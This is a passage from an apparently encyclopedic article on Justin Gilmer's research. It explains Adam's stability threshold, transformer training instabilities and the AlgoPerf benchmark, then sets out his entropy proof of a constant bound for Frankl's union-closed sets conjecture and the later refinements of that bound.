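Exactly at the limit of stability, the weight jumps back and forth between a value and its negative. The gradients alternate in sign and mostly cancel in the average, so $m_{\text{new}} = -m$. Substituting this gives $m_{\text{new}} = g\,(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, which is $g/19$ when $\beta$ is 0.9. The steps are 19 times smaller, so the curvature can be 19 times larger:

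$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta} = \frac{38}{\eta}$$

At a learning rate of 0.001, the limit is 38,000.

This calculation assumes that $P$ stays fixed, but Adam changes it at every step. Cohen and his co-authors therefore compared Adam with a version that kept $P$ frozen. When they used the full training set at each step, the preconditioned sharpness settled around $38/\eta$ for both. Ordinary Adam gave the same result in several kinds of image network, and related algorithms settled near their own predicted limits. With small batches, the preconditioned sharpness stayed lower.

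Once plain gradient descent reaches the limit, the swings keep the weights out of sharper regions, but in Adam they also produce large gradients, which increase $P$ and shrink the steps. The preconditioned sharpness then falls below the limit even if the loss is as sharply curved as before, so Adam can continue into still sharper regions. This happened mostly at low learning rates, while at higher ones Adam tended to escape to flatter regions. For a given training speed, Adam ended up at sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum. The settings that led to flatter solutions also gave better results on new data, but the experiments do not establish that flatness was the reason.

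The $2/\eta$ line was a good rule of thumb for the networks in the 2021 study, but not an exact boundary. The study used momentum, and at a setting of 0.9 the limits for gradient descent with the two standard forms of momentum are $3.8/\eta$ and about $1.36/\eta$. Small batches lower the sharpness further.

Later theory has supported this account of Adam. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) replaces the jagged path of training with a smooth curve through its middle that accounts for the average effect of the swings. These curves accurately predicted long training runs, but they are only practical to compute for small networks and become less accurate at high learning rates. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the same threshold for Adam and suggests that the high threshold, together with Adam's ability to enter sharper regions,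 may explain why Adam is so forgiving.

### Predicting failures in large transformers

Sharpness does not account for every failure. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu, Gilmer and colleagues studied slow divergence that others had reported in large transformers. They trained small transformers at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and found that the same problems appeared at high rates and responded to the same remedies. In one such problem, the scores that determine a transformer's attention grow until almost all the attention falls on a single item. Every run in which a score passed 10,000 diverged. From the trend in smaller models, they predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01, then trained it and confirmed this. The remedy is to normalize the vectors that produce the scores, an idea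 they credit to unpublished work by Gilmer, Andrea Schioppa and Cohen. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), which Gilmer also co-wrote, this normalization stopped an 8-billion-parameter model from diverging.

### The AlgoPerf benchmark

While checking one of the initialization methods in 2021, Gilmer and his co-authors noticed that its inventors had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. The baseline capped gradients at a size of 1 when they were typically around 5, which in effect cut its learning rate to a fifth. Raising the cap to 6 reduced the new method's lead from 0.88 to 0.20 percentage points.

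Such comparisons are common, because whoever invents a training method usually also tunes its competitors. Dahl founded a working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium, to test methods under shared rules. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting benchmark, AlgoPerf. Entrants supply only the training algorithm, while the models, data and hardware stay fixed. The first version had eight tasks, called workloads. Two were in image classification and two in speech recognition, and the other four were predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting molecular properties and translating text.

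The score depends on how long a network takes to reach a target on examples held out from training. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the network must reach an error of 22.6% within 17.5 hours. To set the targets, the organisers tried 200 combinations of settings for each of four standard algorithms, reran the best one 20 times and took the median result.

Let $r$ be an entry's time on a workload divided by the fastest entry's time. The official score is the area under a curve, but it works out as the average over all workloads of

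$$\frac{4-r}{3}$$

with zero for any workload on which the entry misses the target or takes more than four times as long as the fastest. An entry that always takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest scores 0.83. One that is fastest on six workloads but fails on the other two scores only 0.75, so the formula rewards reliability.

The organisers run two separate competitions because tuning takes time too. Under the external tuning rules, entrants specify one range of settings for all workloads, and the organisers try several settings from it and score the fastest. Under the self-tuning rules, the algorithm gets a single run, which includes any time it takes to adjust itself. The first version also included altered workloads, which the organisers drew at random after entries had closed, to penalise algorithms that worked only on the known ones.

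The 2023 paper lists what each of its 25 authors contributed. Gilmer helped write the original rules proposal, the code for the experiments and much of the paper. He also designed several of the altered workloads and ran experiments that showed why the benchmark had to standardise its tasks. He is not an author of either later paper on the results.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo, an entry from Meta, won under external tuning and trained about 28% faster on average than a baseline closely related to Adam. Unlike Adam, which scales each weight's update separately, Shampoo accounts for how weights interact. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no planned reduction of the learning rate during training, won under self-tuning. It was about 8% faster than its baseline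 and was the only self-tuning entry to beat it.

These averages are approximate because they treat an algorithm that missed a target as having reached it just after time ran out. No entry reached every target, and only one reliably reached the target for ResNet-50. To save computing time, the organisers had cut the number of settings they tried under external tuning from 20 to 5.

In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report a later self-tuning round with 13 entries, newer hardware and a ninth workload, a language model. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first but reached only six of the nine targets. The runner-up was supposed to test a new kind of momentum, but its developers had set the momentum to phase in over 500,000 steps, far longer than any of the workloads, so the entry was in practice a well-tuned version of Adam.

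The ranking depended heavily on the exact targets. Muon, a newer algorithm that came sixth, would have come first if every target had been 12% easier. The learning rate was still among the most sensitive settings for every algorithm examined in detail. For one variant of Adam, the best learning rates for the two speech networks barely overlapped, even though both networks learn from the same recordings.

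## The 2022 result on union-closed sets

In the autumn of 2022, while studying why model training fails for his job at Google, Gilmer spent his evenings on Frankl's conjecture, a problem he had failed to solve as a student. A family of sets is union-closed if the union of any two members is also a member. Frankl's conjecture is that every finite union-closed family, except the one whose only member is the empty set, has an element that belongs to at least half of the members.

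For example, these six sets form a union-closed family:

$$\{1,2\},\ \{2,3\},\ \{3,4\},\ \{1,2,3\},\ \{2,3,4\},\ \{1,2,3,4\}$$

The elements 1 and 4 are each in three of the six sets, and 2 and 3 are each in five. The threshold cannot be higher than half, because the 1,024 subsets of the numbers from 1 to 10 form a union-closed family in which each number is in exactly 512 sets.

### Bounds that shrink

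Before 2022, the best bounds for general families depended on the number of sets, $N$. Emanuel Knill proved in the 1990s that some element is in at least about $N/\log_2 N$ of them, and Piotr Wójcik later improved this somewhat. A bound of this kind follows from a short argument:

1. Choose a group $S$ of elements such that every nonempty member of the family contains at least one of them. Discard elements from $S$ for as long as this remains true, and let $k$ be the number left.
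2. Since no further element can go, each $x$ in $S$ has a member of the family that contains $x$ and nothing else from $S$. Unions of these $k$ members produce every nonempty combination of elements of $S$, so the family has at least $2^k - 1$ members. Hence $k$ is at most about $\log_2 N$.
3. Every nonempty member contains one of these $k$ elements, so at least one of the elements is in a $1/k$ share of the nonempty members.

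This guarantees an element that appears in about a tenth of the sets in a family of a thousand, but only a twentieth in a family of a million, and the guaranteed share falls towards zero as families grow. Nobody could rule out a sequence of ever larger families in which the share of sets containing the most common element approached zero.

Other work proved the conjecture for particular kinds of families. In *A constant lower bound for the union-closed sets conjecture* (2022), Gilmer counts over 50 publications that prove special cases or restate the problem. Ilan Karpas, for example, proved the conjecture for families that contain at least half of all the subsets of their elements. In 2021 James Aaronson, David Ellis and Imre Leader proved it for families built from the rotations of a single set around a circle. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*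 (2026) puts their proof into a form that a computer can check.

### A month of evenings

According to Quanta Magazine, Gilmer brought up the problem in 2013 with his adviser, Saks, who had struggled with it himself and nearly threw him out of the office. In mid-October 2022, Gilmer flew east for a friend's wedding and had lunch with Saks at Rutgers. They did not talk about mathematics, but walking around the campus reminded Gilmer of the problem.

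Gilmer began by noting that a family of 100 sets has 4,950 pairs, and that if the family is union-closed, all 4,950 unions must be among the same 100 sets. He wondered how that could happen if every element were rare, and thought information theory might give an answer. On the flight home, he worried that specialists must have already tried the idea without success. He worked on it at night and on weekends for about a month, expecting it to fail, and posted the proof on 16 November.

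### Entropy

The proof compares two amounts of information. The entropy of a random outcome $X$ is the average number of bits needed to report it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

If there are $N$ possible outcomes, the entropy is at most $\log_2 N$, and it reaches this maximum only when all of them are equally likely. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$, the formula becomes

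$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 1 bit when $p$ is one half and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Five flips of a fair coin have 5 bits of entropy, while five flips of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time have only about 0.4.

### The proof

Suppose that a union-closed family has $N$ members, with $N$ at least 2, and that every element is in fewer than 1% of them. Draw two members $A$ and $B$ independently, with every member equally likely each time. Then $H(A) = \log_2 N$. The union $A \cup B$ is also a member, so it has at most $N$ possible values, and therefore

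$$H(A \cup B) \le H(A)$$

For example, if $A$ is drawn uniformly from the four subsets of $\{1,2\}$, it has 2 bits of entropy. The union of two independent draws contains each element with probability 3/4, so it has 0.81 bits of entropy per element and 1.62 in total.

Gilmer proved that when every element is this rare, the entropy of the union is at least 1.26 times that of $A$. The two statements contradict each other, so no such family exists.

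With a single element the increase is easy to see. If $A$ and $B$ each contain it with probability 0.01, their union contains it with probability

$$0.01 + 0.01 - 0.01^2 = 0.0199$$

This is closer to an even chance, so the entropy rises from about 0.081 to 0.141 bits. If the elements appeared independently of one another, adding up these increases would finish the proof.

In a real family they may depend on one another strongly. To deal with this, Gilmer revealed the elements one at a time. Let $A_i$ record whether element $i$ is in $A$, and let $A_{<i}$ be the record for all earlier elements, which we can call the history. The chain rule for entropy splits the total into what each new element adds on average, given its history:

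$$H(A) = \sum_i H(A_i \mid A_{<i})$$

The calculation is complicated because an element can be rare overall but very likely given which earlier elements are in the set. In one of Gilmer's examples, $A$ contains element 1 with probability 0.01. If it does, each later element is in $A$ with probability 0.99, and if it does not, $A$ is empty. Every element is then in $A$ at most 1% of the time. But if $A$ and $B$ both contain element 1, a later element is in their union with probability 0.9999, and its entropy falls from 0.081 bits in $A$ alone to 0.0015 bits in the union.

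This is rare. In 10,000 draws of a pair, we expect both sets to contain element 1 in one draw, and exactly one of them to contain it in 198. In those 198 draws the other set is empty, so the union equals the nonempty set and keeps all its entropy. $A$ contains element 1 in only 100 of the 10,000 draws, so when there are many later elements, the union has almost twice the entropy of $A$.

The general proof follows the same pattern, after a step that Gilmer called crucial. The history of the union mixes $A$ and $B$ together and is awkward to work with. Extra information can never increase the average entropy that remains, so he could replace it with the separate histories of the two sets:

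$$H\big((A\cup B)_i \mid (A\cup B)_{<i}\big) \ \ge\ H\big((A\cup B)_i \mid A_{<i}, B_{<i}\big)$$

These histories are independent, because $A$ and $B$ are. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the next element is in $A$ after history $c$, and $p_{c'}$ the same for $B$ after history $c'$. The key lemma says that if $p_c$ averages at most 0.01, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(p_c + p_{c'} - p_c p_{c'})\big] \ \ge\ 1.26\ \mathbb{E}\big[H(p_c)\big]$$

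In the proof, a history is low if $p_c$ is at most 0.1 and high otherwise. Since the average $p_c$ is at most 0.01, high histories have a total probability of at most 10%.

- If both histories are low, the union has at least 1.4 times the average entropy of the two sets at this element. A low history meets another low one at least 90% of the time, so these pairs supply at least 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26 times what low histories contribute to the entropy of $A$.
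- If one is low and the other high, the set with the low history lacks the element with probability at least 0.9. The union then contains it exactly when the other set does, and so keeps at least 0.9 of that set's entropy. Either $A$ or $B$ may have the high history, so these pairs supply at least 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 times what high histories contribute.
- If both are high, the entropy cannot be negative, and Gilmer simply dropped these pairs.

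Together the pairs contribute at least 1.26 times the entropy of $A_i$ given its history. Summing this over all the elements gives the theorem.

Gilmer had tried neater ways to prove the lemma. One was to prove it for any way of combining two random quantities that increases entropy on average, not just for unions. That general claim is false. For example, a random number from 0 to 3 has 2 bits of entropy, and recording only whether each of two independent copies is odd or even also gives 2 bits. But if the history already reveals whether each number is odd or even, the combination has no entropy left, while each number still has 1 bit. So he estimated the terms directly, in a way he described as "quite wasteful", and did not try to optimise the 1%.

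### The limit at 38%

How far could a less wasteful version go? When each set contains an element with probability $p$, independently of everything else, the union contains it with probability $2p - p^2$. The entropy formula gives the same value for a probability and for one minus that probability. As $p$ increases towards one half, the union therefore loses its advantage when

$$2p - p^2 = 1 - p$$

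This rearranges to $p^2 - 3p + 1 = 0$, whose solution between 0 and 1 is

$$p = \frac{3-\sqrt{5}}{2} \approx 0.382$$

If two independent random sets each contain an element with probability $p = 0.4$, their union contains it with probability 0.64, and the entropy falls from 0.971 to 0.943 bits. Gilmer suggested in his paper that a sharp version of the lemma should raise the bound to $(3 - \sqrt{5})/2 \approx 0.382$, the value of $p$ above which the entropy starts to fall.

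Five days later, three proofs of it appeared within hours of each other, one by Ryan Alweiss, Brice Huang and Mark Sellke, one by Zachary Chase and Shachar Lovett, and one by Will Sawin. Luke Pebody reached the same constant.

Chase and Lovett extended the bound to approximately union-closed families, in which nearly all pairs have their union in the family, and proved that the bound cannot be improved for them. One such family, on a large number of elements, consists of every set containing slightly more than 38.2% of the elements and every set containing at least 61.8%. The smaller sets vastly outnumber the larger ones, so each element is in only about 38.2% of the family. The union of two random smaller sets almost always contains more than 61.8% of the elements, because $2p - p^2 = 1 - p$ when $p \approx 0.382$, so it is also in the family. Any proof that still works when a few unions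 are missing, including Gilmer's original argument, therefore cannot give a bound above 38.2%.

He had also proposed a way to reach one half. When $p$ is close to one half, some unions are much more likely than others, and his argument ignored this. Let $D(A \cup B \,\|\, A)$ be the KL divergence, which here measures how far the probabilities of the different unions are from those of $A$. For independent uniform draws from a union-closed family,

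$$H(A\cup B) + D(A\cup B \,\|\, A) = H(A)$$

Gilmer conjectured that, for any distribution in which every element has probability below one half and $H(A) > 0$, the left side is strictly larger. This would have contradicted the equation and proved Frankl's conjecture. By 27 November, when he updated his paper, Sawin and Ellis had each constructed counterexamples. Sawin's also showed that the extra term cannot improve the bound without further assumptions about the distribution. Neither example comes from uniform draws from a union-closed family, so neither disproves Frankl's conjecture.

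### Gains since 2022

Sawin had also pointed out that the bound could be raised past 0.382 by drawing $A$ and $B$ so that they are not independent. Each set must still be uniform on its own, but the upper bound on entropy does not require independence. In the example with $p = 0.4$, the union of independent sets contains the element with probability 0.64. If the two sets both contain it or both omit it more often than independent sets would, that probability can fall to 0.5, where the entropy reaches its maximum of one bit. However, the histories then also depend on each other, which makes the averages much harder to control.

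Lei Yu and Stijn Cambie used this idea to reach about 0.38234. Jingbo Liu then introduced a wider class of dependent draws, in which the two sets share some randomness and are independent once that randomness is known. He proved a further small improvement and found numerical evidence that about 0.38271 was possible.

In September 2026 Jiang (2026), in *Entropy bounds and global couplings for union-closed families*, proved a bound of 0.38288525 with research assistance from GPT-6. The proof takes a weighted average of the union's entropy under two ways of drawing the sets, with about 81% of the weight on independent draws and 19% on draws that share randomness. Both kinds of union belong to the family, so the average cannot exceed $\log_2 N$. If $p$ is the share of sets that contain the most common element, the average is also at least

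$$\frac{1-p}{0.61711475}\,\log_2 N$$

Comparing the two estimates gives the bound. The lower estimate depends on inequalities in two variables, which Jiang proved by hand near the edges of their range and by computer elsewhere. The program uses intervals rather than rounded numbers, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

Costa and Sadhu (2026), in *Beyond Liu's 0.382709 Threshold for the Union-Closed Sets Conjecture*, posted in October, raised the bound by about five billionths, to 0.38288525497. They also combined independent draws with one of Liu's dependent ones, though a different one from Jiang's, and relied on a computer for some of the inequalities. The approaches are similar because Jiang had started from an auxiliary function that Simone Costa developed earlier. Both papers prove that their methods cannot get past about 0.38288526, so almost nothing is left to gain this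 way. Dependent draws have added less than 0.001 to the 2022 constant, and the bound is still more than 0.117 below one half.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a full proof of Frankl's conjecture or a counterexample to it. *The weighted union-set conjecture is false* (2026) refutes a weighted variant, not the original. OpenAI's October collection covers many well-known combinatorial problems, including Seymour's second-neighbourhood conjecture, but the 37 combinatorics topics in Fortnow's selection do not include Frankl's conjecture.

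### How Gilmer explained it

Gilmer told Quanta Magazine that his only explanation for succeeding after six years away from mathematics was that "being in machine learning biased my thinking". This is plausible, because entropy and KL divergence are common tools in machine learning, and someone who uses them at work may think to try them sooner. The AugMix loss Gilmer had worked on was built from KL terms.

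But Gilmer said in the same interview that he already knew information theory during his year on the problem, and it is common in combinatorics, the field he had studied, so he did not need machine learning to learn about it. The proof uses no result from machine learning. Its main tools are the chain rule and the effect of conditioning on entropy, which are both standard in textbooks. He kept *Elements of Information Theory* beside him to look up formulas he had forgotten.

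He also had help that was not available in 2013. He said he was encouraged by ideas from an open collaboration on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's blog. The collaboration, which started in January 2016, after Gilmer had finished his doctorate, had explored stronger versions of the conjecture and found some of them false. Saks and Swastik Kopparty, who had both collaborated with Gilmer when he was a student, discussed the work with him and read early versions. This help is a more specific difference from his first attempt than a change in his way of thinking, but it does not explain why the collaboration's participants missed the argument. Gilmer himself was a little surprised that nobody had thought of it before.

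The years away also put Gilmer at a disadvantage. Some of the mathematicians who reached 38% found the step fairly straightforward and wondered why he had not taken it himself. He said he was "a bit rusty" and had got stuck on the technical analysis.
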